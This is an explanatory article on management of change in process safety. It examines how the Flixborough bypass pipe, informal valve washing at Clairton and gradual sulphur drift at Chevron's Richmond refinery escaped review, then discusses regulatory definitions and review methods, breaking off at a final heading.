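# Management of Change in Process Safety and the Accumulation of Small Modifications

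## The Flixborough explosion and the origin of change review

Management of change is the procedure that a plant handling dangerous chemicals uses to identify, assess, authorise and record a proposed modification before anyone makes it. It is part of process safety, the branch of engineering concerned with preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes. Process safety engineers most want to prevent a loss of containment, the escape of a hazardous material from the vessels and pipes that hold it. They use safeguards, which are equipment or procedures, such as a relief valve or an alarm, that prevent an accident or limit its harm. To find out which safeguards a plant needs, a team carries out a process hazard analysis, a structured study of what can go wrong and what would stop it.

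Such an analysis applies only to the plant as it was when the team studied it. Fitters reroute pipes, operators find easier ways to start the plant up, people leave, and any of these changes can invalidate an assumption behind the analysis. Management of change is meant to catch these problems before they cause harm. The same difficulty arises wherever a safety argument relies on a fixed description of something that people keep changing. A proof that an AI system is safe, for instance, holds only for the specification and the model of the world used to check it.

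Engineers usually trace change review to the explosion of 1 June 1974 at the Nypro chemical works near Flixborough, a village in north Lincolnshire, England. The fullest account is the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of a Court of Inquiry that sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses. The Court concluded that a well designed plant had blown up because of "a modification which destroyed its integrity". That modification, a temporary pipe, was the last of several changes, and the earlier ones explain why it was installed.

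### A chain of changes

The works made caprolactam, the raw material of nylon 6. In 1972 Nypro completed an expansion from 20,000 to 70,000 tons a year. The new section used a different chemical route, which blew air through hot liquid cyclohexane, a solvent that behaves much like petrol. The liquid ran by gravity through six reactors, each a little lower than the one before, at 155°C and a pressure of about 8.8 kg/cm2 (about 8.6 bar). Only about 6% of it reacted on each pass, so a large volume had to circulate. Cyclohexane boils at about 80°C in the open air, so liquid escaping through a large hole would flash into vapour at once. Short pipes 28 inches across joined the reactors, and each pipe contained an expansion bellows, a corrugated steel sleeve that let the hot vessels move without straining the pipework.

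Each reactor had a powerful stirrer. The first change came late in 1973, when Nypro switched the stirrers off to save power during an electricity shortage. Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Turney in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the plant lost no efficiency and kept running without them. Ralph King, a chemical engineer who worked for Nypro's consultants during the inquiry, recalled in Process Engineering's *Flixborough 25 years on* (2000) that the operators restarted the stirrers, found the one in reactor 4 bent, and permanently removed it. In both accounts, reactor 4 no longer had a working stirrer.

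At some point reactor 5 developed a small leak, and staff sprayed it with cooling water to dilute the escaping cyclohexane. The water contained nitrates, which can crack mild steel under stress. The managers did not know this. On the evening of 27 March 1974 cyclohexane was leaking from reactor 5 again, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long in its outer shell. Metallurgists later attributed the crack to the nitrates. King thought this explanation was incomplete because, according to 1976 guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, nitrates crack mild steel only where the stress is already abnormal. This suggested to him that high local stress had come first.

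The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer and the only person at the company whose job was to judge such things, had left early in the year, and the post was still empty on the day of the explosion. A colleague with an electrical qualification was coordinating the engineering department, and the two most senior managers were chemical engineers. Nypro knew this was a weakness and had told its engineers they could call on J. F. Hughes, a senior engineer with a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, which owned 45% of Nypro. Turney notes that nobody contacted Hughes about the bypass.

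At a meeting on 28 March, six managers and engineers decided to remove reactor 5, connect reactor 4 directly to reactor 6, and restart with the remaining five reactors. Only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting before anyone had found the cause of the crack or inspected the other reactors. The others saw the connection as what the Department of Employment report calls "a routine plumbing job", and nobody noticed that the two openings were at different heights. The Court cleared everyone of knowingly running a risk, but had no doubt that the wish to resume production had kept them from recognising the danger.

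The fitters finished the pipe on the evening of 29 March, and the section was running again by 4 am on 1 April. Hughes told the Court that, if asked, he would have refused to restart until the other reactors had been inspected. The other reactors did not cause the disaster, but the Court thought that the delay alone might have prevented it. Inspection would have kept the plant shut for several days, and in that time somebody would probably have examined the pipe more closely.

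### The bypass pipe

The openings were 28 inches across, and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Because the openings were at different heights, the fitters welded three lengths of this pipe into a dog-leg, with a sloping piece between two level ones and a mitre joint at each bend. They bolted the assembly between the two existing bellows.

A bellows stretches, so it cannot hold the end of a pipe in place against internal pressure as a rigid pipe wall can. When a pipe sits between two bellows, the pressure *P* acts over the bellows' cross-section *A* and pushes inward on each end of the pipe with a force *PA*. Teng-yang, Sollows and Venart's *Froude Modeling of the Flixborough “By-pass” Pipe* gives the bellows a mean diameter of 749 mm, so *A* is about 4,400 cm². At a pressure of 8.8 kg/cm², the force is nearly 39 tonnes, close to the Court's figure of about 38.

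In a straight pipe, the two thrusts would have acted along the same line and only compressed it. In the dog-leg, they acted along parallel lines 2*e* apart, which produced a turning moment of 2*PAe*. Only the bellows resisted this moment, and each had to supply a sideways force *F* = *PAe*/*L*, where 2*L* is the distance between their centres. *F* was about 2.8 tonnes, which is small beside the 38-tonne thrust, but manufacturers do not design bellows to take any sideways force. The assembly could therefore fail in two ways. The bellows could "squirm", suddenly and permanently bulging out of line, or the pipe could fold at a mitre joint, where the bending was greatest.

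The engineers could have suspected these problems from existing guidance. The bellows maker's guide warned, with diagrams, against putting two bellows out of line in one pipe without proper support, and the relevant British Standard called for guides and anchors. Nobody at Nypro consulted either. The engineers calculated only that a 20-inch pipe would carry the flow and that it would withstand the pressure as a simple straight pipe. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Four scaffold poles held the assembly up while the fitters bolted it in, but nothing held it down or stopped it moving sideways. The area engineer had sketched a proper support, fixed to the reactor plinth, but nobody built it and the engineer did not insist. The Court found that the welding was good.

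The fitters then tested the plant by filling it with nitrogen at 4 kg/cm2. They found a leak, removed the pipe and re-welded it, and afterwards raised the pressure to 9 kg/cm2 and found no leaks. This test checked for leaks but gave little evidence of the pipe's strength. The plant's relief valves opened at 11 kg/cm2. They could protect the bypass from excess pressure only if it could withstand 11 kg/cm2, and no one had shown that it could. The British Standard required a test at 1.3 times the "design pressure" but did not make clear whether that meant the working pressure (giving 11.4 kg/cm2) or the relief setting (giving 14.3, the figure Turney uses). Either test would have exceeded the relief setting. The Court believed that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

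The modification had made the safety valves inadequate, although nobody had altered them. They still worked and still opened at 11 kg/cm², but part of the plant could now fail at a lower pressure.

### The explosion and its cause

The bypass gave no trouble for two months. One witness saw it lift slightly off its poles under pressure but was not concerned. Workers wrapped it in insulation sometime after the restart. On 29 May the operators shut the plant down to repair a leak elsewhere, and in the early hours of Saturday 1 June they began to warm the plant up again.

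During a warm-up the operators shut off the automatic pressure control and vented excess gas by hand. Nitrogen was scarce that day, so they had reason to vent as little as possible. On the morning shift a technician let the pressure reach 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm2 before venting. The Court was emphatic that this was proper practice, because it carried no danger on the original plant, where the relief valves were set well above that pressure. We can't know what the afternoon shift did, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the instruments. The Court thought it quite possible that the pressure climbed to about 9.2 kg/cm2 again, this time with reactors 4 and 6 at full heat. The insulation would have made the bypass hotter than at the April start-up, which would have weakened the steel.

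At about 4.53 pm the bypass tore away, leaving two 28-inch holes. A flame, possibly at the hydrogen plant, ignited the cloud of escaping vapour, which exploded with a force that the Court estimated at 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 more. Outside the works, the police counted 53 casualties, and hundreds of other people had less serious injuries. A preliminary survey found damage to 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. The blast also destroyed the main office block, which would have been full on a working weekday.

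Investigators found it easier to show that the pipe was inadequate than to explain how it ruptured. They built a full-size replica and heated it to 160°C. Its bellows squirmed at 9.8 kg/cm2 but did not burst until 14.6 kg/cm2, far above any pressure the plant was likely to have reached. D. E. Newland, a professor of engineering at Sheffield, explained how the pipe could have failed at a lower pressure. As a bellows squirms it swells, and the gas behind it does work on the pipe and sets it swinging. If the bellows are stiff, the pipe may gather enough speed to fold at the lower joint and tear both bellows off. Softer bellows are safer because they give way at a lower pressure and less violently, and the replica's bellows happened to be soft.

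Newland's calculations, in an appendix to the Department of Employment report, put the pressure at which the bellows would squirm at 150°C between 8.8 and 10.3 kg/cm2, depending on their stiffness. There was a low chance that folding and rupture would follow at 9.3 kg/cm2, an even chance at 9.9 and a high chance at 10.6. In Turney's retrospective, the bellows were highly likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 barg (bar above atmospheric pressure), which is close to the top of Newland's scale when converted. The design was unsafe because all these pressures are below the relief setting. But the pressure on the day was probably nearer 9.2 kg/cm2, at which rupture was possible but improbable by Newland's method. The Court accepted this and said that a more likely explanation would displace its own.

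Several people have proposed explanations for why the bypass failed. John Cox, who advised Nypro, argued that a nearby 8-inch pipe burst first in a fire and that a small explosion then knocked the bypass down. The Court rejected this as a long run of unlikely events, each dependent on the one before, and compared it to balancing ten billiard balls on top of one another. King (1975), in *Mechanism for a Transient Pressure Increase*, proposed that water had collected at the bottom of the unstirred reactor 4 and boiled violently when it met hot cyclohexane. Turney reports that later laboratory work by Tim Snee found a sudden pressure rise of almost 4 bar, enough to exceed the relief setting. Snee's *Interaction Between Water and Hot Cyclohexane in Closed Vessels* (2001) concluded more cautiously that only larger experiments could establish how far water had contributed. Teng-yang and colleagues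 ran water through a one-sixth scale model and found that the flow shook the pipe at close to its natural frequencies. This could have started a fatigue crack in one bellows at normal pressure, although the rubber cuffs in their model did not match the stiffness of real bellows. SOE's *Flixborough revisited* recounts a 2007 debate in which Cox and Venart disagreed about the trigger but agreed that the design of the bypass was the ultimate cause. The regulator has not settled on one version either, and HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* allows that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have come first.

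The dispute matters less for change review than its length suggests, because the pipe would probably have failed a proper strength test whichever trigger is right. King's theory is the exception. If it is correct, the rupture resulted from two changes made months apart, one to save electricity and the other to replace a reactor. A reviewer could have checked the bypass against every engineering manual and still missed the stirrer. Even in the Court's simpler account, insulation and an otherwise harmless venting habit both brought the weak pipe closer to its limit.

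### What the inquiry recommended

The Court's main recommendation was that any modification should be "designed, constructed, tested and maintained to the same standards as the original plant". It also wanted a competent person to inspect and test pressure systems containing hazardous materials after any significant modification and before restart, and it asked for the rules on modified steam boilers to be extended to these systems. It wanted the British Standard on pressure tests clarified and water tests made compulsory. Nypro had tested with nitrogen, and compressed gas does far more damage than water if a pipe bursts. The Court also recommended that when an important post was vacant, companies should take special care over decisions its holder would normally make. Turney interprets this last point in modern terms, as meaning that the engineer's departure was itself an organisational change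 that should have been examined as thoroughly as a change to the plant's pipes.

The principle of equal standards is sound, and it would have caught the bypass if anyone had applied it. But it applies only to work that people already recognise as a modification, and the managers at the March meeting did not think they were redesigning a pressure system. A company also needs a routine that makes people stop and ask whether a job is a modification, and Nypro had no adequate routine for this. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005) notes that industry in general had not yet developed the idea of managing change in 1974.

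The Court saw the accident as a coincidence of errors "very unlikely ever to be repeated", and it was probably right about that exact combination. Regulators drew the broader conclusion that any alteration can make a sound plant unsafe, and they wrote it into law over the next two decades.

### From 1974 to 1996

Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974, and it came fully into force on 1 April 1975. On 12 May 1975, the employment minister Harold Walker told the Commons he was astonished that no regulations governed pressurised processes like Nypro's (Hansard, 1975). He promised to introduce some, and a committee of experts on major hazards was already at work. In 1982 the European Community adopted a directive on major industrial accidents, named after Seveso, the Italian town that suffered a toxic release in 1976. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals;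 Explosives and Blasting Agents* (OSHA, 1992) lists Flixborough beside Seveso among the accidents that prompted the directive. Britain implemented it through regulations in 1984 and replaced them in 1999 with the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations. In the United States, later disasters led to regulation, above all the 1984 gas release at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and ordered the Labor Department to write a chemical safety standard requiring employers, among other things, to keep written procedures for managing change. OSHA, the department's workplace safety agency, issued that standard on 24 February 1992. The same amendments also made the Environmental Protection Agency responsible for preventing accidental releases, and its 1996 Risk Management Program rule extended the requirement to manage change to the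 protection of people and the environment outside the factory.

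## Deciding what counts as a change

A job that looks like ordinary plumbing may never reach a reviewer, as the Flixborough bypass showed, and the later steps of the procedure can't make up for this. A fitter, supervisor or maintenance planner with other work waiting usually decides whether a job counts as a change, so they need a test they can apply quickly.

In the United States, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, first issued in 1992, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to facilities that affect a process under the standard. It exempts only a "replacement in kind", defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Some such exemption is unavoidable, because plants constantly replace worn seals, bolts and pumps.

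### Replacement in kind

OSHA's definition compares the new part with the specification, not with the old part. A pump from a different manufacturer is a replacement in kind if it meets the specification, but an exact copy of the old pump is not if the old pump never met it. *Management of Change* (2017), the European Commission Joint Research Centre's criteria for inspectors of major-hazard sites, counts any replacement part that is not identical to the original as a change. It exempts "the substitution of the same elements" and adjustments to instruments and controls within pre-defined ranges. This test counts more substitutions as changes than OSHA's does, but it exempts an exact copy of a part that never met the specification.

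Two invented examples show where the American test gets difficult. In the first, the stores have run out of the usual graphite gasket, the ring of soft material that seals a joint between two pipes, and the fitter finds a rubber one of the same size. If the specification for that pipe lists graphite, the rubber gasket fails the test and someone has to review it. If it lists only a size and a pressure rating, the rubber gasket passes, and nobody has to consider whether the solvent in the pipe will make it swell. The engineers could instead specify any gasket suited to that solvent at 150°C. That wording is safer, but the fitter can't tell from a label whether the rubber gasket qualifies and has to ask an engineer, which is almost a review in itself.

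Now suppose that a control valve wears out and the supplier offers a newer model. It has the same body, flanges and pressure rating, but a wider opening inside. For a liquid, the flow through a valve is roughly

*Q* = *C*√(Δ*p*/*G*),

where Δ*p* is the pressure drop across the valve, *G* is the density of the liquid relative to water, and *C* is a coefficient that depends on the valve's internals. If *C* is 25% larger, the new valve passes 25% more liquid when it sticks fully open. The relief valve on the vessel downstream may have to carry all of that flow, and if its designer allowed a margin of only 10%, it is now too small. The new control valve meets the piping specification in every respect. It conflicts with the calculations behind the relief system, which are in a different file that a maintenance planner has little reason to open. The safety valves at Flixborough became inadequate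 in much the same way.

So the test is only as reliable as the written specification, and OSHA does not define "design specification". It requires employers to compile written information on their equipment, including the materials of construction, the piping diagrams, the basis of the relief system's design and the codes the designers used. They must also record safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure and composition. Where the original technical information on a process no longer exists, the employer may develop it alongside the hazard analysis. This is sensible for old plants, but a team that works backwards from the existing plant may write an earlier, unreviewed change into the specification. An identical replacement for the changed part would then count as "in kind".

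A specification can also exist without anyone using it. On 11 August 2025, a cast-iron valve broke at the Clairton Coke Works, a U.S. Steel plant near Pittsburgh that bakes coal into coke for blast furnaces, and the escaping gas exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026), the company's engineering documents called for valves of this kind to have carbon-steel bodies. Carbon steel tends to stretch or leak before it breaks, whereas cast iron can snap without warning. But the documents dated from the 1990s and had no designated owner, and the company's engineers told CSB investigators that nobody maintained or enforced them.

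After the explosion, U.S. Steel replaced some of the damaged valves, including the one that had broken, with what the CSB calls "in-kind replacements constructed of cast iron". The new valves were like the old ones, but they were not in kind in OSHA's sense when judged against the documents that called for carbon steel. The company could reply that those documents were only guidelines, but then it is hard to say what specification the new valves satisfied.

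### Informal practices: the Clairton explosion

Replacing a part usually generates a purchase order, but a working practice can change without any paperwork. The working practice for the Clairton valve had changed in this way before the valve broke.

The valve was 18 inches across and dated from 1953. Workers used it to shut off the gas supply to a battery, a row of coke ovens that share walls. It closed by lowering two parallel discs into the pipe. The gas left a tarry residue in the seats on which the discs closed, and this sometimes kept a valve from shutting fully. U.S. Steel's procedure for "exercising" valves (closing and reopening them to check that they moved) allowed workers to use steam at up to 10 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). When steam did not remove the residue, the crew had to cancel or extend the job that required the valve to be closed, so they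 started washing the seats with pressurised water. They had been doing this for at least three years, and one worker told investigators that it had become "the status quo".

Managers knew about the washing. A separate procedure they had approved for isolating a battery briefly mentioned high-pressure water as a remedy for valve problems but gave no instructions for using it. Nobody at U.S. Steel or MPW, the contractor that supplied the water, had analysed what could go wrong.

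The company did review jobs it recognised as hazardous. On 28 July 2025, nine employees and three contractors met to plan the replacement of a cracked valve further along the same pipe. They approved a written procedure for shutting off and clearing the gas, but it did not include washing the isolation valve. A supervisor then arranged the washing separately, to make sure the valve would close on the day of the replacement. None of the people who washed the valve had been at the meeting.

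On 11 August they connected a pump truck to a port between the valve's two discs and lowered the discs while the water ran. Once the discs were closed, or nearly closed, the water had no way out. The valve was rated for 50 psig and the pump could deliver much more, although investigators could not establish the actual pressure. The cast-iron body cracked all the way round. U.S. Steel estimated that only about 19 pounds of gas escaped before it ignited, but control rooms and a break room were less than 20 feet above the pipe, and none of them could withstand an explosion. Two employees died, 11 people were injured, five of them seriously, and the damage was estimated at $52.5 million.

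The CSB found that the missing procedure, the missing hazard analysis and generally weak process safety management had contributed to the accident, and that the siting of the buildings had made it worse. It did not treat the washing as an unreviewed change. It compared U.S. Steel's systems with a 20-element framework from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and discussed ten elements in which the company had fallen short, including operating procedures, training and contractor management, but not management of change. None of the OSHA citations listed in the report come under the standard's paragraph on change. U.S. Steel is contesting its citations and has argued that the standard does not cover its coke oven gas.

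The CSB's diagnosis seems reasonable, although one could argue that the investigators missed something. Going from low-pressure steam to water from a pump truck looks like a change of procedure, and a reviewer would have checked the pump's maximum pressure early on. But the investigators also found that U.S. Steel had no written procedure for removing residue from valve seats, and that even the steam was documented only for warming the valve. Change review needs a baseline, and here the workers had no approved method to depart from. A supervisor could only have compared the new practice with an old habit.

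### Gradual shifts: sulphur at Richmond

Chevron's refinery at Richmond, California, had both a baseline and change reviews. On 6 August 2012 a pipe in its crude oil distillation unit ruptured and released hot oil, part of which vaporised into a large cloud. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the cloud engulfed 19 employees, who narrowly escaped serious injury, and about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks. Sulphidation corrosion, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil eat away steel, caused the rupture. The corrosion speeds up as the temperature or the sulphur content rises.

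Both the sulphur content of the crude and the temperature of the oil entering the pipe had risen. The CSB's draft *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013) traces the changes back almost three decades. In 1984 about 85% of the refinery's crude came from Alaska's North Slope and contained about 1% sulphur. Chevron then bought more foreign crude, and by 2012 the sulphur content of its crudes had risen by nearly 85%, with a 32% increase between 1998 and 1999. The temperature rose from 625°F (about 330°C) in 1992 to 680°F (360°C) in 2002.

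Chevron carried out a change review whenever it introduced a new crude, but these reviews covered general operating questions and left out sulphidation corrosion. Nobody reviewed the upward trend in sulphur. The blended crude always stayed below the limit in the unit's design basis, so comparing each crude with that limit would have shown no change. However, the limit applied to the unit as a whole and did not ensure that a particular carbon-steel pipe would last as long when the crude contained more sulphur.

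An earlier modification had made this pipe more vulnerable. The original design included equipment that removed hydrogen sulphide, the most aggressive of the sulphur compounds, from the oil in this part of the unit, which allowed the designers to use carbon steel. Chevron took the equipment out of service in 1991 without reviewing the effect on corrosion. No federal rule on change management applied, because OSHA's standard did not yet exist, but this was a discrete decision that a review could easily have caught. The rise in sulphur is harder to catch, because there is no single purchase of crude at which the change became significant.

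The effect on the pipe was large. The section that failed lost about 33% of its original wall thickness from 1976 to 2002, or about 1.3% a year, and a further 57% of the original thickness in the next ten years, or 5.7% a year, measured near the rupture. The wall was originally 0.322 inches thick, and the CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) gives 0.13 inches as the default thickness at which industry guidance calls for an alert. At the average rate up to 2002, the pipe would have reached that thickness in about 2023. It burst in 2012, when the thinnest part was down to 0.03 inches.

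The lack of a change review was only part of the problem. In 2002 an employee noticed the higher temperature, concluded that it would speed up the corrosion, and recommended more inspection and possibly a better steel. The same year, an inspector found accelerated thinning in that section and recommended upgrading it at the next major shutdown, in 2007. The CSB counted at least six such recommendations by staff in the ten years before the fire, and management did not implement them. A formal review of the sulphur might have forced a decision, or management might have failed to act on that too.

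The team that did the unit's 2009 hazard analysis considered a leak or rupture of this pipe but did not list corrosion as a possible cause. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) explains that Chevron's teams identified corrosion mechanisms only if a member happened to know about them. California's regulator, Cal/OSHA, inspected the refinery after the fire and issued citations, but none were for failing to review the rise in sulphur.

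The same kind of corrosion that caused the Richmond fire also caused one at Chevron's Salt Lake City refinery in 2002, after staff had monitored the pipe for 30 years according to industry standards. Temperature and hydrogen sulphide levels had both been rising in the years before the pipe failed. The monitored points were on a steel that corroded much more slowly than the steel that failed.

### Ageing

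Ageing also changes equipment, but nobody proposes the change, so there is nothing to review. A pipe gets thinner or a spring gets weaker while the drawings stay the same. American rules cover this through a separate duty to inspect and test equipment. Under OSHA's standard, the employer must correct any deficiency outside "acceptable limits", which the written process safety information defines, so this duty also depends heavily on the documents.

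This division of labour is reasonable as long as the two systems exchange information. Inspectors decide how often to measure a pipe partly from how fast it has corroded, and a change in the process can make that history useless. The American Petroleum Institute's piping inspection code therefore calls for inspectors to take part in approving any change that may affect piping. At Richmond, the change in feedstock contributed to the ageing of the pipe, and the CSB concluded that Chevron had not complied with the code because it never reviewed the rising sulphur or adjusted its corrosion monitoring.

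### Staffing and organisation

Organisational changes also affect safety without altering any equipment, and regulators disagree about how to bring them within the rule. OSHA's list covers chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not people. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from OSHA's director of enforcement programs to its regional offices, explains that a reorganisation, staff cut or budget cut needs a change review if it leads to a change in one of the five listed items. A company must review a staff cut that leaves too few operators to follow the existing operating procedures. It must also review a maintenance budget cut that makes it test its equipment less often, since this alters its maintenance procedures. Changes among head-office staff with no role in operations or maintenance are outside the rule.

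This reading of the text is workable, but it covers personnel decisions only indirectly. Somebody has to notice that such a decision will alter a procedure or equipment, and the managers who make it may know little about either. The memorandum lists staff experience as an example, provided that the change directly affects a covered process. Even so, a company that loses its only qualified mechanical engineer, as Nypro had before Flixborough, may not need to alter any written procedure.

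The CSB had wanted OSHA to amend the standard itself and considered a memorandum much less permanent. It also worried that the interpretation might not survive an employer's appeal, because the standard's wording might not give employers fair warning of what it required.

In Britain, HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003) advises companies to give "proportionate consideration" to all organisational changes, large and small, including those with no obvious connection to safety. The regulator had found that companies often examined such changes less thoroughly than changes to plant. Its example is the 1992 fire at the Hickson & Welch works in Castleford, which killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel that contained potentially unstable sludge. After a recent reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders reporting to an overworked manager had organised the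 cleaning.

HSE recommends that a company assess an organisational change in two ways. The first is to map every task and responsibility from the old organisation to the new one, to see whether any have been lost or whether one person now has too many. The second is to test the new arrangements against realistic emergencies, because a shift with enough people for a normal day may have too few for an emergency. To make the assessment easier, HSE suggests that large companies keep a register of the people with a role in controlling the major hazard, and of their tasks. The register gives a reviewer something to compare the change with, much as a design specification does when a pump is modified.

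Most of this is advice, though HSE states that companies that follow it will meet their general legal duties. The law is stricter for nuclear sites, whose licences require them to control any change to organisational structure or resources that may affect safety, and to get the regulator's agreement before making the most significant changes.

California's oil refinery safety regulation, adopted in 2017 after the Richmond fire, goes further than the federal approach by making the management of organisational change a separate duty. A refinery has to assess the effects before it cuts staffing, changes the length of shifts or substantially adds to employees' responsibilities. This duty applies even if the decision won't alter a procedure or a piece of equipment, which closes the main federal gap for refineries.

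### How wide the definition should be

The obvious response to these cases is to widen the definition. The Joint Research Centre defines a change very broadly, as anything, permanent or temporary, "which may have some influence on safety conditions". As written, this covers the washing at Clairton, the sulphur at Richmond and an engineer's retirement at any site.

One difficulty with reviewing every maintenance job as a change is the number of reviews. Suppose that a plant carries out 10,000 jobs a year and that a full review takes eight person-hours (both figures are invented). The reviews would take 80,000 person-hours a year, the full-time work of more than forty people. No plant will pay for that, and if managers try to do it with existing staff, the reviewers will probably start approving forms without reading them closely. HSE similarly warns that too many organisational changes at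 once can leave some or all of them without adequate attention.

The other difficulty is that the test is circular. A fitter has to do a small hazard assessment to decide whether a job may influence safety, when the test is supposed to decide whether the job needs one. OSHA's definition avoids this because anybody can compare a label with a specification in a few minutes. But people using it will miss whatever the specification leaves out, such as the solvent that makes the gasket swell.

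In practice, sites can manage the workload by checking many jobs briefly and fully reviewing only a few. With the same invented figures, a ten-minute check of every job takes about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. The Joint Research Centre allows for such a preliminary screening to decide how much effort a change needs. It also recommends that any member of staff should be able to start a review, and that companies should give site-specific examples of changes, including replacement parts that appear to be in kind but are not. HSE similarly advises sorting organisational changes into categories, with more senior approval for those that matter more to safety.

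A screening step still leaves the hardest judgement to the person who has the least time to make it. A plant may gain more by improving its specifications than by widening its definition of a change. If the piping specification for a control valve includes the maximum flow that the relief system can handle, the planner will notice when a replacement valve can pass more than that, without needing to know why the limit matters.

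Neither a wider definition of change nor a better specification would have been enough at Richmond, because the reviews that took place left out the relevant hazard and the sulphur never exceeded the written limit. Drift of this kind may not involve a job that anyone could screen. To catch it, someone has to choose a quantity in advance, record the value that the safety calculations assumed, and start a review when the measured value moves too far from it, even if it is still within the design limit. Periodic reviews of the whole plant have to catch drift in quantities that nobody thought to measure.

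## How a single change is reviewed, from request to start-up

Once someone recognises a job as a change, other people must examine it before the plant runs with it. OSHA's standard requires American employers to address five matters first: the technical basis for the change, its impact on safety and health, modifications to operating procedures, the time period necessary for the change, and the authorisation requirements. Other paragraphs of the standard cover training, updated documents and a final check before start-up. OSHA lets employers decide how deeply to study a change and who may approve it, so companies have worked out much of the procedure themselves.

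The Flixborough bypass is a useful example to follow through the review steps because its defects are now well known. Suppose Nypro's engineers had submitted the request on 28 March 1974 under a modern procedure, with managers just as keen to restart within days.

### The request and its technical basis

The person who wants the change first describes it and explains why the plant needs it. According to Richard Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On: How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, the usual package contains a description, copies of the plant's controlled drawings marked up to show every part of the change, and supporting documents such as calculations. These let a reviewer who was not at the planning meeting check the design.

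Mundy considers it a common mistake at this stage to settle on a solution before studying the problem and the alternatives. The company may then carry out a poor option, or discover the flaw halfway through and have to restart the review. The bypass request would have had this fault, because it dealt with the lost production but left the crack in reactor 5 unexplained. A reviewer could have sent it back for that reason alone.

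The package would also have contained only a chalk drawing and the calculations for a simple straight pipe. Someone with no knowledge of engineering could have rejected it by checking it against a list of required documents. But the engineers would probably then have copied the chalk drawing onto paper, attached the straight-pipe calculation and resubmitted the request, which would now have looked complete. Checking the documents can catch a design that has no technical basis, but an engineer has to review the design to recognise that it is wrong.

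### Choosing how to study the hazards

The reviewers next use the package to work out what could go wrong. They should finish with a list of the hazards the change creates or worsens, the safeguards against each one, and any required actions. They usually choose between three methods.

The quickest way to review a change for hazards is with a checklist. Reviewers answer prepared questions, such as whether the change affects a relief valve or needs a new operating procedure. This takes minutes and helps reviewers remember common hazards, but it covers only those the checklist's author thought of. In a what-if study, a small team that knows the process asks open questions, such as what happens if a pump stops or somebody closes a valve. The team can find hazards that a checklist omits, although the result depends heavily on who takes part.

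A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is more systematic. The team divides the plant into sections and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each combination, such as "more pressure", the team looks for possible causes, works out the consequences and asks whether the existing safeguards are good enough. Studying a large modification can take several people days.

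OSHA accepts all three methods for analyzing the hazards of a whole process but does not prescribe one for a change. Mundy recommends a HAZOP for complex process changes. Early advice was much stricter. *Flixborough* (Turney, 2014) quotes an article from the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, published soon after the explosion, that called for thorough hazard and operability studies even of minor modifications. Few plants could do that for every change today.

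The choice of review method depends mainly on how far the change's effects can spread and how familiar they are. A checklist is probably enough for an extra pressure gauge on an existing branch. A new drain line may justify a what-if study, because someone could leave it open or connect it to the wrong tank. A change that affects several vessels by altering the flow or the path to a relief valve calls for a HAZOP. Reviewers have to choose the method before they know what the hazards are, so a sensible procedure lets them begin with a short study and move to a longer one when a question proves hard to answer.

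The bypass would have qualified for a HAZOP, and "more pressure" would have been among the first combinations the team considered. The team could easily have identified late venting as a possible cause, since operators vented by hand. The relief valves were the safeguard and opened at 11 kg/cm², so the team would have had to ask whether the new pipe could withstand that pressure, a question a chemical engineer could raise without any experience of bellows.

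Even if a reviewer had asked whether the pipe was strong enough, the Nypro team might have recorded an action to confirm its strength, given it to one of the people who had done the straight-pipe calculation, and accepted the same calculation as the answer. Skelton, a chemical engineer interviewed by Chemistry World, recalls being taught fluid mechanics without the part on forces at pipe bends, which people generally considered mechanical engineering.

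Mundy similarly suggests that even a formal review might have missed the danger from nitrates in the cooling water sprayed onto reactor 5. To catch it, a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes would have needed to talk to each other during the review.

### Approval and the time limit

The approver receives the finished study and its list of actions, then decides whether the change may go ahead and on what conditions. In systems that work well, according to Mundy, changes that leave more risk go to more senior managers for approval, and the people who assess a change are sufficiently independent of those who proposed it. Many sites also use a database that blocks the next stage until someone with the right competence has signed.

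At Flixborough, requiring a signature from a particular discipline would have been more useful than requiring a senior one, because senior managers attended the meeting and agreed to the plan. If the procedure had required approval by a chartered mechanical engineer, nobody on the site could have given it, and the managers would have had to telephone Hughes, the engineer at the National Coal Board subsidiary. A clerk could have enforced this rule, but it has to specify a qualification. If it had required only the head of engineering's signature, the electrically qualified colleague who was coordinating the department might have signed.

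Approval also fails when signing becomes a formality or there is too little time to do it properly. Some companies have an emergency route for urgent changes, with a short review immediately and a fuller one at the first opportunity. Mundy accepts the need for this because plants run through nights and weekends, when few engineers are available, but says the short review must keep the core of the normal process and competent people must always be available to carry it out. The emergency route also tempts managers who are losing production, and Nypro's managers would probably have asked to use it.

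The approver must also decide how long the change may last. Nypro intended the bypass to be temporary, so a modern form would have shown an expiry date, but this would almost certainly have made no difference. The pipe failed after two months, and any limit long enough to be useful to the company would probably not have expired by then. The bypass was unsafe from the first day, whereas time limits address the separate and common problem of temporary equipment that stays in place too long.

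### Training, documents and the check before start-up

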